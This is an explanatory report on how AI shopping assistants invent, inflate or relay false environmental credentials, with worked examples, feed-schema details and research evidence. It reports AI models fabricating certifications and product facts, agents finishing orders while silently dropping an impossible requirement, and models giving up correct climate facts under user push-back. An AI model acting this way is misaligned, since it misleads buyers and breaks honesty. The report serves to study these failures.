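# False and inflated environmental claims about products in AI answers

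## When is a green claim in an AI answer greenwashing?

Greenwashing means presenting a product or a company as better for the environment than it is. People usually associate it with packaging, advertisements and corporate reports. Shoppers and travellers now also ask AI assistants environmental questions, such as whether a coat contains recycled fibre, whether a hotel holds a sustainability certificate, or which of two detergents does less harm. The answer may contain an eco-credential, which is any factual claim that presents a product as better for the environment, such as a certification, a recycled share or a carbon figure. A false eco-credential in an AI answer can mislead a buyer just as a false label can, even if nobody at the shop, the manufacturer or the AI company wrote it or wanted it.

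Whether a green claim in an AI answer counts as greenwashing depends on how much weight the definition gives to intent. *Green claims*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, uses a definition from the environmental law charity ClientEarth, which describes greenwashing as public messaging that makes a company look more climate friendly and sustainable than it is. ClientEarth adds that certain companies use greenwashing to distract consumers from the damage they do, which implies that someone is trying to distract them. In late 2024, Which? researchers reviewed a sample of 1,000 online product listings with green claims. Some listings only left information out, and the researchers conceded that many of their bad examples might not be deliberate and might fall outside ClientEarth's definition.

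By contrast, the EU's three financial supervisors do not require intent. ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) defines greenwashing as any sustainability-related statement or action that does not "clearly and fairly reflect" the real profile of a company or product, and adds that misleading claims can arise "either intentionally or unintentionally". The supervisors had banks, insurers and investment funds in mind, but their definition fits AI answers better than ClientEarth's, because a shopper who pays extra for a certificate that does not exist loses the same money whether the cause was a lie or a software error. Whether a statement misleads is a separate question from who is responsible for it, though it is fair to object that "greenwashing" is an accusation and an accusation needs a culprit. A definition that required proof of intent would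 exclude most of the misleading green claims that can appear in AI answers.

Even before chatbots, a false green claim could reach shoppers without anyone lying. Which? points out that brands usually supply approved wording for their products, retailers may edit it, and the brand's later corrections can take a while to reach the shop's page, so it is often unclear who wrote the text a customer reads. AI is another source of such claims. Trellis' *Algorithmic greenwashing*, an opinion article by practitioners, describes an AI agent they built to help companies with nature and biodiversity, using a database of more than 1,000 vetted resources. In one trial, the user was a food processor in Kenya whose customer had sent a biodiversity questionnaire. The agent immediately drafted polished answers in the usual corporate language without asking what the company had measured. In other trials, it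 invented resources. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns corporate reporting rather than products on a shelf, but it is a clear case of green overstatement that no one requested or intended.

The phrase "AI greenwashing" more often refers to technology companies' claims about the climate effects of AI itself. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined prominent claims that AI will help the climate and found that 26% cited published academic research, while 36% cited no evidence. Mother Jones' *Big Tech's claims that AI can help fix the climate crisis* (2026) reports that the sample contained 154 statements, most of them about older, narrower machine learning rather than the energy-hungry chatbots behind the current boom in data centres. A follow-up, *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax* (Joshi, 2026), contests the chipmaker's claim of a "consensus" that AI will be a net benefit for the climate.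 These disputes concern companies' statements about their own footprint, which are separate from the claims a chatbot makes about products.

### What an ecolabel is

In the strict sense, an ecolabel is a voluntary mark that a programme awards to a product after an independent body has checked it against published environmental criteria. The international standard for such programmes is ISO 14024, and its third edition, ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), came out in May 2026. In the traditional vocabulary, which Open Contracting Partnership's *Guide to ecolabels* sets out, a Type I label comes from a third party, rests on several criteria and takes the product's life cycle into account, while a Type II label is a company's claim about its own goods. The standard is partly meant to keep the two apart. The draft of the new edition, which iTeh Standards' *Environmental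 statements and programmes for products* reproduces, lists preventing "unwarranted self-declared ecolabels" among its expected benefits.

The EU Ecolabel is a Type I label. The European Commission's *Setting EU-wide standards of environmental excellence* describes criteria that run from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. When the Commission adopted them, roughly the best 10 to 20% of products on the market could meet them. National bodies check each application and can later demand documents from a licence holder or visit the premises. By March 2026 the label covered 116,692 goods and services, according to the European Commission's *EU Ecolabel surges ahead in 2026, going from strength to strength* (2026). Germany's Blue Angel is also a Type I label. According to Blue Angel's *Our label for the environment*, the environment ministry owns the label, the German Environment Agency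 develops the criteria, a jury decides on them, and a separate company, RAL, certifies the products.

The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) covers only textiles made with organic fibre. Global Standard's *Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) Version 8.0* (2026), which was published in March 2026 and binds all certified companies from March 2027, requires a product to contain at least 70% certified organic natural fibre. A product with 95% or more may be labelled "organic", while one with between 70% and 95% must be labelled "made with (x%) organic materials". The standard also sets rules on chemicals, waste water and working conditions. Approved certifiers inspect companies along the supply chain, usually on site and once a year, and issue certificates that follow the goods from one company to the next. The finished label shows the grade, the certifier and a certification number.

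A company can hold a GOTS certificate that lists the kinds of product it is able to make to the standard, but a shop may refer to GOTS in connection with a product only if that finished product is itself certified and fully labelled. A careless AI summary turns "this company has a GOTS certificate" into "this shirt is GOTS-certified", which is a different claim.

A seller's own mark, such as a green leaf or the name of an "eco" range, may look much the same on a screen. *What is ecolabelling*, from the Global Ecolabelling Network, an association of Type I programmes, contrasts its members' labels with "arbitrary 'green' symbols or claims made by providers". The network has an interest in that contrast, and a seller's mark can be honest. The test is whether anyone other than the seller has checked the claim. Ownership doesn't settle this, because EU rules let a seller own a certification scheme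 so long as a legally separate and independent body monitors compliance, as the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains.

Words like "sustainable", "green" and "eco-conscious" name no requirement, so nobody can check them, as they could a certification, until the answer says in what respect the word applies and compared with what. In its glossary for British readers, Which? notes that "eco-conscious" has no legal definition. In the EU, rules in force since 27 September 2026 restrict such words unless their meaning is explained alongside them.

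### One jacket and four ways to get it wrong

In an invented example, an online shop sells a jacket made of 30% recycled polyester and 70% new polyester made from petroleum. The seller calls the jacket "eco-conscious", but it has no certification. If a shopper asks how green the jacket is, an assistant with these facts could answer accurately in two sentences by giving both percentages and adding that "eco-conscious" is the seller's phrase and that no certification supports it.

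Suppose the assistant instead answers, "This jacket is GOTS-certified." That is an invented credential, meaning an eco-credential that appears in no source and is false. The claim could not be true here, because GOTS requires at least 70% organic fibre and prohibits new polyester, and the jacket contains no organic fibre. The jacket's recycled content would also be a problem. The standard caps recycled synthetics at 20% for most goods, or 30% if the material comes from old textiles, and forbids mixing new and recycled fibre of the same type in one product. Someone who knows the standard can reject the claim without checking a certificate register, but most people buying a jacket don't know it.

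*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a paper on AI-written reasons for recommending greener products, warns that language models can produce plausible-sounding but unsubstantiated claims, and describes the problem as largely untested where sustainability is concerned. In a test of general shopping advice by the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection, reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should they?*, ChatGPT and Claude in some cases recommended laptops that do not exist. The test did not look at green claims, but chatbots that invent products can presumably invent environmental certificates too.

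An inflated claim restates a true but limited environmental fact as something broader or stronger. The assistant might answer "This jacket is made of recycled polyester" when the figure is thirty per cent, and a normal reader would think it meant the whole jacket. People also make inflated claims without AI. Which? found a sofa bed on the website of the retailer Argos described as "FSC-certified meaning the materials used for this product are responsibly sourced". FSC certification, from the Forest Stewardship Council, can apply only to wood and other forest materials, and the listing gave no information about the sofa bed's polyester and foam. Another listing advertised dog food from a "carbon negative" manufacturer, but the calculation covered the factory, offices and staff and left out the supply chain, which is a far larger source of emissions. The GOTS slip from company to product is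 also an inflated claim.

Or the assistant might say, "This is an eco-conscious jacket." This is a relayed claim, because the assistant has repeated the seller's adjective without checking it. "The seller describes the jacket as eco-conscious" would also be a relayed claim, but a milder one, since the buyer can see that it comes from the seller. Without the attribution, the seller's slogan looks like an outside opinion, which is more serious if users tend to see chatbots as neutral advisers, as Swissinfo reports. False "Made in USA" labels are a close parallel outside the environmental field. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Walmart AI Bots Ignore Known 'Made In USA' Label Fraud* covers a study which found that the two companies' shopping assistants can often recognise such labels as false, while the listings stay up.

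The wording of an answer does not always show which failure produced it. If the jacket's seller had falsely written "GOTS-certified" in the listing, the same sentence from the assistant would be a relayed claim rather than an invented one. The buyer would be no better off, but the remedy would be to check the seller's claims instead of restraining the model from inventing credentials. Counting these failures therefore requires comparing each answer with its source text. Failures can also combine, as when an assistant repeats the sofa bed listing and relays a claim that a human had already inflated.

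In the fourth form, a platform makes the claim without a sentence, by attaching a badge to the jacket, such as a green leaf with the words "sustainable choice", or by including the jacket in the results when a shopper ticks a "sustainable" filter. The Commission's *Questions & Answers* treats such imagery as a possible claim in its own right: depending on the context, the average consumer may see a leaf placed beside a logo or a statement about sustainability as a trust mark. If the platform's rule for the badge is "contains recycled material", the jacket with 30% gets the same leaf as one with 100%, and a shopper who sees only the leaf cannot tell them apart. Regulators have already pressed Booking.com and Zalando to drop badges of this general kind. An AI assistant that reads the badge in the platform's product records can also tell the shopper that the jacket is sustainable.

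### Three kinds of system

A retailer's assistant is a chatbot that a shop or marketplace runs on its own site. The largest examples are American. Amazon launched Rufus in 2024 and replaced it with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon counted more than 300 million customers who used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon says the assistant draws on its product catalogue, customer reviews, customer questions and answers, and information from across the web. Much of a catalogue is text that sellers supplied. Walmart's Sparky answers questions about products, summarises reviews and compares items, according to the company's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025).

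A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers product questions among many others. It may not have seen the shop's record of the jacket, and may rely on what it learned in training or finds on the web. An AI overview is an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its ordinary results. The person reading it typed a search and may not have meant to consult an AI.

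The three increasingly overlap. Amazon's assistant runs partly on Claude Sonnet, a model from the same family that powers a general-purpose assistant. Walmart has announced integrations with both ChatGPT and Gemini. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon's customers once had to click an icon to open Rufus, but now see AI-written comparisons and suggestions by default when they search. A retailer's assistant therefore now behaves much like an AI overview. The distinction is still useful because the systems have different information when a shopper asks about the jacket. A retailer's assistant probably has the seller's listing, which includes "eco-conscious" and perhaps the 30% as well. A general-purpose assistant may have only the brand's name and a lot of other people's writing about outdoor clothing.

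## How does an assistant come to state a credential the product lacks?

Suppose someone types "find me an eco-friendly rain jacket under $150" into ChatGPT, and a shop that sells rain jackets has sent its product data to OpenAI. The system searches, collects product records and web pages, picks a few products and writes a reason for each. A false environmental credential can enter at each of these steps. Researchers have found shopping systems making several of the mistakes that could cause this, but almost all involved ordinary product facts, such as price or material, rather than environmental claims.

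### From the query to the answer

Assistants often rewrite a request before they search. *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that pick products from the open web, found that models with a search tool often built the new query around a brand, even when the shopper had described what the product should do. Handled this way, a request for an environmentally friendly jacket would become a search for outdoor brands with an environmental reputation, and many of the results would describe companies rather than particular jackets.

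The search then draws on very different kinds of sources. Target, Best Buy and other large retailers share their catalogues with ChatGPT, and products from Shopify shops are included automatically, according to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*. When customers ask about products and trends, Amazon's assistant also retrieves material from publications such as Good Housekeeping and Vogue, according to Amazon. A search can therefore return an article about a brand's environmental programme alongside the listing for one of its jackets, and the model has to distinguish between the two.

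ChatGPT then selects products based on the shopper's intent, supplied data such as price, description and reviews, and reasoning that the model generates, according to Search Engine Land's summary of OpenAI's documentation. Alchempro's *ChatGPT introduces smart shopping with curated product listings* adds that the system considers responses the model produced before it ran any new search. A general impression of a brand from training could therefore help a jacket get selected before the model has confirmed anything about it on a web page.

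In the last step, when it writes the answer, ChatGPT may simplify the product titles and descriptions it receives and add its own labels, such as "Budget-friendly", to product pictures, according to OpenAI's *Using shopping research in ChatGPT*. OpenAI recommends that shoppers check for themselves that a product meets their needs.

### Which green facts the product feeds can hold

A product feed is a structured file of product data supplied by the seller, and its fields determine which facts arrive in a form that software can check. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Product feed schema* had no field for a certification, the share of recycled material or a carbon figure. To give ChatGPT such a fact, a seller must put it in the free-text description or in the optional "material" field, which asks for the principal materials and has "Leather and rubber" as an example. The jacket's seller would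 probably enter "Polyester". OpenAI also tells sellers to omit optional values they do not know, so a record without a certification looks the same whether the jacket has none or the seller forgot to mention it.

OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) make the merchant responsible for accuracy. The merchant warrants that the information is and will remain "complete, correct and current", and the terms put no duty on OpenAI to verify it. OpenAI can ask a merchant to fix discrepancies between the feed and the merchant's own website, but this only tests consistency, so the jacket's seller would pass if both described it as "eco-conscious".

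Google's feed does have a dedicated field for certifications. Google's *Certification [certification]* requires sellers who use it to name the certifying authority and the certificate, and in some cases to give a code. Google's examples are EPREL, the EU's register of energy labels, and a French carbon dioxide class for vehicles. Wombatech's *Best practices for Energy Star labeling*, a copy of a Google help page, adds the American ENERGY STAR mark. All of these concern the energy use or emissions of appliances and cars, so none applies to a jacket.

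Google checks some of these entries. When the field was new, Search Engine Roundtable's *2023 Google Merchant Center Product Data Specification Updates* reported that Google looks up the product in the EU register and displays the energy class it finds there. Google's *How to fix* page covers certificate names that the stated authority does not support, and *How to fix* from GoDataFeed, a feed software vendor, describes an error for codes missing from the certifier's database.

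But the checks leave gaps. Google tells sellers it will not disapprove any product for failing the field's minimum requirement, and a seller can leave the field empty and write "certified" in the description. Google may also fill in the field itself, using the product's barcode and part numbers, so a wrong number could bring in another product's certificate. Expired certificates are also a risk, because the expiry date is optional in the certification record that Google's *Resource* page describes for manufacturers.

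Amazon documents the most checking. Its Climate Pledge Friendly programme puts a green leaf on products that hold at least one of more than 50 certifications. According to Amazon's *Climate Pledge Friendly*, sellers get a product certified, enrol it and wait for approval. In Amazon's *Sustainability labels are shifting shopping decisions*, a manager describes using computer vision, AI and certification documents to confirm each product's status. This is the company's own account, and it gives no error rate, although the programme grew from 25,000 products in 2020 to more than two million in 2025. Amazon's description of its assistant mentions neither the leaf nor the database behind it, so it is unclear whether the assistant consults either.

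### Guessing at a missing fact

When a product record lacks a fact, the model may supply a likely one. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, several of them current flagships, on 169 shopping requests with a fixed set of product records and no web access. The researchers left gaps in the records unfilled and gave the models four principles for a good reply, including grounding their claims. The models still added product facts that the records did not support. These additions, together with unjustified assurances that a product would suit the shopper, made up most of the failures on basic requirements. The two best models passed about 95% of the basic checks, so they make such errors only occasionally. The test covered product facts in general, across 17 areas of retail.

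*Shopping Companion* (2026) analysed 69 failed shopping runs by GPT-5, an older model. In 27 of them, the agent claimed features such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe" that the product page had not confirmed, typically because it had inferred them from the product's title. A language model sorted the failures into categories, so the counts are approximate. *Sentry* (2026) presents a method for helping AI agents recover from their mistakes. Two of its rules are that the agent should not infer a product's material from its title and should look for a different product if it cannot verify a missing attribute. A title like "Eco-conscious rain jacket" could lead an agent to make the same kind of inference, but these experiments did not set out to test environmental features.

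Retailers' own assistants also guess at product details, if sellers' complaints are accurate. In *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details*, a forum thread started by Seller_Ggt6s7zXEwLbA, another seller wrote that Amazon's assistant had described a product as nut-free when it contained several kinds of nuts. This is one person's report, and it concerns food rather than an environmental claim.

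A general-purpose assistant with no record of the jacket doesn't even have a product title to guess from. But if its model was trained on thousands of articles about an outdoor company's environmental campaigns, it could easily produce the word "certified" next to the company's name. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the brand-heavy searches in *AgenticShop*, but none of these experiments tested whether a green reputation leads to invented credentials.

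### Attaching a real certificate to the wrong thing

Sometimes the certificate exists but belongs to another product in the range, the parent brand or a single component. People make this mistake too, as in the Argos listing that applied the wood's FSC certification to the whole sofa bed. In *Shopping Companion*, the agent invented or misattributed specifications or prices in eight of the 69 failed runs. This is weak evidence that assistants misattribute certificates, because the category combines invention with misattribution and covers product details in general.

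The structure of a product feed can cause the error before any model reads the feed. In OpenAI's format, each size or colour has its own row, and a shared group number links the rows. Suppose a jacket comes in a recycled version and an ordinary one, and the seller pastes the same description into both rows. The ordinary version is then described as recycled. OpenAI warns sellers that its format will not reconcile conflicting values.

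Amazon evidently takes the risk seriously, because its leaf programme automatically checks for bundles that mix organic and non-organic products. Certifiers can help by tying each certificate to specific products. Green Seal, an American certifier, asks companies for the Amazon product numbers of the goods it has certified, which makes it harder to apply the credential to a brand's uncertified products.

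### Losing the qualifier

An assistant can also produce a false claim by shortening a true one. OpenAI simplifies product descriptions to make them easier to read, since merchants word the same product differently. But shortening a long description can easily drop a percentage.

An assistant could misdescribe the jacket this way without anyone inventing a claim. Suppose the seller's description reads "eco-conscious rain jacket, 30% recycled polyester, 70% new polyester". The system shortens this to "Eco-conscious recycled polyester rain jacket". The shopper asked for something eco-friendly, so the model writes that the jacket is "a sustainable choice made from recycled polyester". Each version looks like a reasonable summary of the one before, yet the last is false for most of the fabric. The error would show up only if the final answer were checked against the original description, because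 the shortened title already omits the 30%.

This sequence is hypothetical. OpenAI's help page confirms that ChatGPT may rewrite descriptions, but it does not show that the rewriting removes qualifiers. In *CARTBench*, the nearest experimental evidence, Dai and colleagues identified a recurring failure in which a model turned a stated attribute into a guarantee that the product would suit a particular user. Going from "contains recycled fibre" to "right for an environmentally careful buyer" would be the same kind of error, but they did not study recycled content.

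### When the question assumes a green product

A request for "an eco-friendly jacket" implies that one is available. The accurate answer may be that none of the products on offer has evidence to support the description. But the user has asked for a recommendation, and AI agents are known to finish tasks by skipping the parts they cannot do. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that completed the feasible steps of an order and submitted it without the last requirement, which was impossible to meet. In most such cases, the agents' written reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the problem.

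*AgenticShop* found that models often wrote detailed product explanations even when the links they cited were invented. The models drew on what the prompt said about the user, and so described the product as having what the shopper wanted.

Suppose the shopper now asks for a certified eco-friendly rain jacket under $150. The assistant offers the example jacket because it keeps out rain, costs $129 and has "eco-conscious" in its description, and OpenAI's feed has no certification field that could rule it out. When the assistant explains the match, the easiest wording to reuse is the shopper's own, so it calls the jacket "certified", a word that appears nowhere in the seller's data. The credential comes only from the shopper's question, unlike the error in the earlier example, which began with a true figure.

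Amazon's assistant stores users' preferences, such as a liking for organic produce, and takes them into account in later answers. A stored preference like this could lead it to state an environmental credential that a jacket lacks, even if the user didn't ask for a sustainable one.

Even when a model corrects a false assumption, the user may miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested models in several languages on questions that contained false statements, and ran a study with 300 crowdworkers. The models tended to bury their disagreement in agreeable or indirect phrasing, and the phrasing affected how well they corrected people's beliefs. The study did not concern products, but a similar answer about a jacket would be "Great choice, this is a popular eco-conscious jacket, although only part of the fabric is recycled."

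### What happens when the user argues

A shopper can also push back with a reply such as "Are you sure? I thought this brand was sustainable." The best recent evidence on how assistants respond comes from climate science. On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of 33 models. The models were 88 to 96% accurate on established climate facts, depending on the test, according to Geographical's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026). IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that even the strongest models were only 71 to 77% accurate when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim.

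For the pressure experiment, the researchers asked 15 of the models to assess common misconceptions, including the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to a Russian-language account, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the user first posed as a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, which alone did not change the models' accuracy. The user then objected confidently and offered counter-arguments over several rounds.

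*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users pushed back, and that all 15 models gave way on some answers. Roughly eight in ten of these concessions came at the first sign of disagreement, and a bare "I don't think that's right" was often enough. That proportion is of concessions, not of all answers. If accuracy started near 90%, a fall of 35 points would still leave more than half the answers correct.

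The study concerned climate science, so its figures don't measure how often models make false claims about products. Its findings still bear on shopping. The models gave up facts that a vast scientific literature supports, so it would be surprising if they held more firmly to a little-known fact about one jacket. The user's stated role made no difference until the user began to argue, so a shopper who disputes an answer may affect it much more than one who only sounds environmentally minded.

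### The language of sustainability reports

Language models have trained on decades of reassuring prose that companies have published about sustainability. Practitioners writing in Trellis blame this material for the stock corporate answers their biodiversity agent gave, even though it could draw on their database. Across their tests, the agent presented companies' actions as favourably as possible, a tendency they call "constructive optimism".

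Unlike the shopping benchmarks, this evidence is about green language, but it is much less rigorous. The Kenyan food processor was a composite character, and the article gives no numbers and infers the cause from how the output sounded. It also mentions that developers train models to be helpful, which could produce the same cheerful tone even if the training data contained no sustainability reports. The article's tests cannot separate the two explanations.

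If the mechanism does affect shopping answers, it would probably produce vague praise more often than invented certificates. An assistant might describe the jacket as "a step towards a more responsible wardrobe", which nobody could check.

### Pages written for the assistant

Sellers have a commercial reason to put green language where assistants will find it. WordLift, a vendor that advises them, describes feed attributes as facts that the agent "mentions, contrasts, and turns into answers". It recommends describing what a product is for and which constraints it meets, such as sustainability. One of its example phrases is "vegan leather", which does not tell a buyer what the material is.

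Google encourages sellers to supply more text of this sort. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center conversational attributes* lists Google's optional "conversational attributes", which include a field for questions and answers and another for links to documents. Google says these attributes help AI systems understand products. A seller could use the first field to ask "Is this jacket sustainable?" and answer "Yes". Google's *Insights for AI-powered shopping experiences coming soon* (2026) also announced reports for sellers on their brand's visibility in AI answers and how to improve it.

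Much of this is harmless or even useful. A seller who enters "30% recycled polyester, no certification" leaves the model less to fill in. But the measure Google offers sellers is visibility, and entering "no certification" may not improve it. Evidence that the advice works is also weak. PPC Land's *8 Google Merchant Center attributes your feed needs for AI Mode* cites an 80% improvement after one client enriched its product data, but the figure comes from the consultant who did the work and refers to advertising.

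Political propaganda provides the clearest evidence that people can plant claims in AI answers. In August 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about a fabricated story about a Moldovan politician that a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites had spread. Six of the ten repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The models have changed since then, and a shop with one exaggerated listing lacks the reach of a propaganda network. But the seller of an obscure jacket may have an easier task, because its own page may be the only detailed source about the product.

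### Reading a badge as proof

An assistant that finds a platform's badge in the product data may treat it as proof that the product is sustainable, regardless of what the badge requires. Amazon can award its leaf badge on the basis of a single certification, and packaging efficiency is among the features its label displays. An assistant that reads only the leaf could call a product "sustainable" when it earned the badge for efficient packaging. The answer would then be inflated even though Amazon's check had worked.

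It can also be unclear who has checked a product. Amazon's *Sustainability Features* lets merchants show the leaf on their own websites, and presents it as a signal that a product has a "verified third-party sustainability certification". Yet Amazon says elsewhere that it has created certifications of its own. A general-purpose assistant may encounter the leaf as a line of text on a merchant's site. Amazon also supplies advertising copy, such as "Look for the leaf to discover certified products". An assistant that summarises a page with this slogan could easily apply "certified" to everything the merchant sells, including products without the leaf. None of the published tests described here shows an assistant making this mistake, so for now the risk is inferred from how the badges work and how models have handled other product data.

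## How often do assistants invent or overstate credentials, and do buyers act on them?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that checks eco-credentials in AI answers against certifiers' registers. Without such an audit, nobody can say how often assistants invent or inflate credentials. No published experiment seems to have tested whether shoppers pay more for a product because an assistant invented a certificate for it. The available evidence is indirect and comes from company climate reports, general knowledge tests, a test involving a fictional company, and purchase experiments that mostly lacked either the green claim or the AI.

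Consumer organisations have come closest to the missing audit of eco-credentials. The Australian group CHOICE compared chatbots' product suggestions with test results from its own accredited laboratory. Its *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports that Meta AI recommended a portable cot whose mattress the laboratory had found too soft to be safe for a baby. Kmart disputed the finding and produced reports from other laboratories. In Britain, Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers, but the topics it lists, such as personal finance, health and travel, do not include environmental claims. An audit of eco-credentials could check assistants' answers against certifiers' registers in much the same way.

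### What models add to green text

One journalist has run a single trial that comes close to a test of green claims. For Ethical Consumer's undated article *Temu and the world of AI generated greenwash*, the writer gave ChatGPT the two-page code of conduct of Temu, an online discount marketplace, and asked it to assess the company's sustainability credentials. ChatGPT wrote that Temu "appears to be committed to ethical and sustainable business practices". Ethical Consumer's own researchers had scored the company 0 out of 100. The writer noticed no outright falsehoods in the answer, which mostly rephrased the code. The claim is still inflated, because it relies on a document that sets out what the company expects as evidence of what the company does. One trial cannot show how common such claims are.

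The larger experiment concerns climate disclosures, the reports companies make about their emissions. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used answers about targets and progress that 100 European companies had given to CDP, an organisation that collects such disclosures. None of the 100 was on CDP's list of leading companies. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write three greenwashed versions of each answer. The first had no restrictions. For the second, they told the model not to present plans as completed actions or targets as results. For the third, they set a length limit as well.

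One company had written only that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. In the unrestricted version, the model added that the company had already achieved a 10% cut, a figure it had made up. In the version with the accuracy rule, the model left out the 10% figure but still wrote that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which the original did not mention.

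Across the 100 companies, "several" of the answers written under the accuracy rule contained fabricated claims, especially percentage cuts in emissions. The paper doesn't give a number, and a paragraph earlier it states that the researchers saw no completely false information under this rule, so even a rough rate can't be worked out from it. The versions with a length limit seemed to contain the fewest fabrications. A model that has to write more than its source contains must add material that isn't in the source, and the same may be true of an assistant that writes three paragraphs about a jacket with a two-line listing.

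The experiment shows that telling a model to keep the facts fixed does not reliably work. It is much weaker evidence about shopping, because the researchers asked for greenwash, which a shop presumably does not do, and because GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024.

### How often models guess

An assistant that doesn't know whether a jacket is certified can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on general-knowledge questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it could not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for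 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures measure how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the fact, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that knew nine answers in ten and guessed wrong on half of the rest would have a hallucination rate of 50%, but only 5% of its answers would be false. For eco-credentials, though, the rate on unknown facts may be more relevant, since models have probably learned very little about most individual jackets.

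It is unclear from the figures whether the models could search the web. This matters because a model that can search may find the answer on a certifier's page instead of guessing. If the models had no search, the rates would probably overstate the problem for an assistant that looks products up. In either case, the test was not about eco-credentials. The difference between models is still relevant, because two leading models released in the same season can differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess. A rate measured on one assistant would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

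Assistants that use search can also rely on false information in the results. Fractl, a digital marketing agency, invented a company with no website, customers or history and placed it alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs reports that six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94 to 100% of runs. Two more recommended it less often or with caveats. Only the newest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and explained that the company could not be verified.

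Fractl sells marketing, so it benefits from a finding that brands can easily get into AI answers. The percentages also depend on the set-up. The researchers put the fake company among six results themselves, so the test did not measure how often a fake would reach the results on the real web. It also tested whole companies, not their certificates. Still, a model that recommends a company without confirming that it exists is unlikely to have looked up its licence number.

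### From an error rate to a share of false claims

Even if someone measured how often an assistant describes uncertified products as certified, readers could misjudge what share of its certification claims are false, because most products have no certificate. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, of which 100 are certified. Its assistant correctly reports the certification of 90 of them and omits it for the other ten. It also describes 5% of the 900 uncertified products, or 45, as certified. A shopper who asked about every product would read 135 claims of certification, of which 45, or one in three, would be false.

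The same assistant would be right about 945 of the 1,000 products, because it also correctly makes no claim of certification for 855 uncertified ones. The shop could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy. But a shopper who sees the word "certified" needs to know how often it is true, which here is two times in three.

In general, let *p* be the share of products that are certified, *s* the share of certified products that the assistant identifies, and *f* the share of uncertified products that it wrongly credits. Then

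share of certification claims that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

With *s* held at 90%, the result depends heavily on the other two quantities:

| Certified products out of 1,000 | Uncertified products wrongly credited | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
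| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |

All these inputs are invented, but they show that the same model could be fairly trustworthy on a specialist site where half the stock is certified and mostly wrong on a general marketplace. Demanding certificates are the riskiest kind for an assistant to mention because fewer products hold them, which raises the share of claims that are false at any given error rate.

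Real shoppers do not ask about products at random, which could have two opposing effects that nobody has measured. Someone who asks about certificates is probably looking at products with green marketing, and more of those may be certified, which would lower the share of false claims. But their listings also contain more words like "eco-conscious" that a model could misread, which would raise *f*.

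### Does AI wording change what people buy?

A false credential costs a buyer money only if it influences the purchase. There is reasonable evidence that the wording of AI answers can influence purchases, but no comparable evidence for environmental claims.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego recruited 70 people to read either original customer reviews or AI-written summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The abstract of the study's paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025), describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means readers of summaries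 were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. An earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested four models on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models turned a negative review into a positive summary in 1.4 to 2.2% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

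So the 32 points are the effect of an AI reversing a review's verdict, and an ordinary summary would presumably have a much smaller effect. The experiment is more comparable to an assistant inventing a credential, which also gives the buyer the opposite of the truth, than to one leaving the "30%" out of a claim about a jacket's recycled content. The experiment was also small, and participants only said what they would buy.

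The same research also produced a 60% hallucination rate, but this does not measure how often shopping answers are false, because it comes from a separate task that involved no products. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products. In the actual task, the researchers showed models real and falsified versions of news items from after the end of their training and asked whether each was true. In the earlier version of the paper, a model got credit only if it classified both versions correctly. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and several small open ones, all now old.

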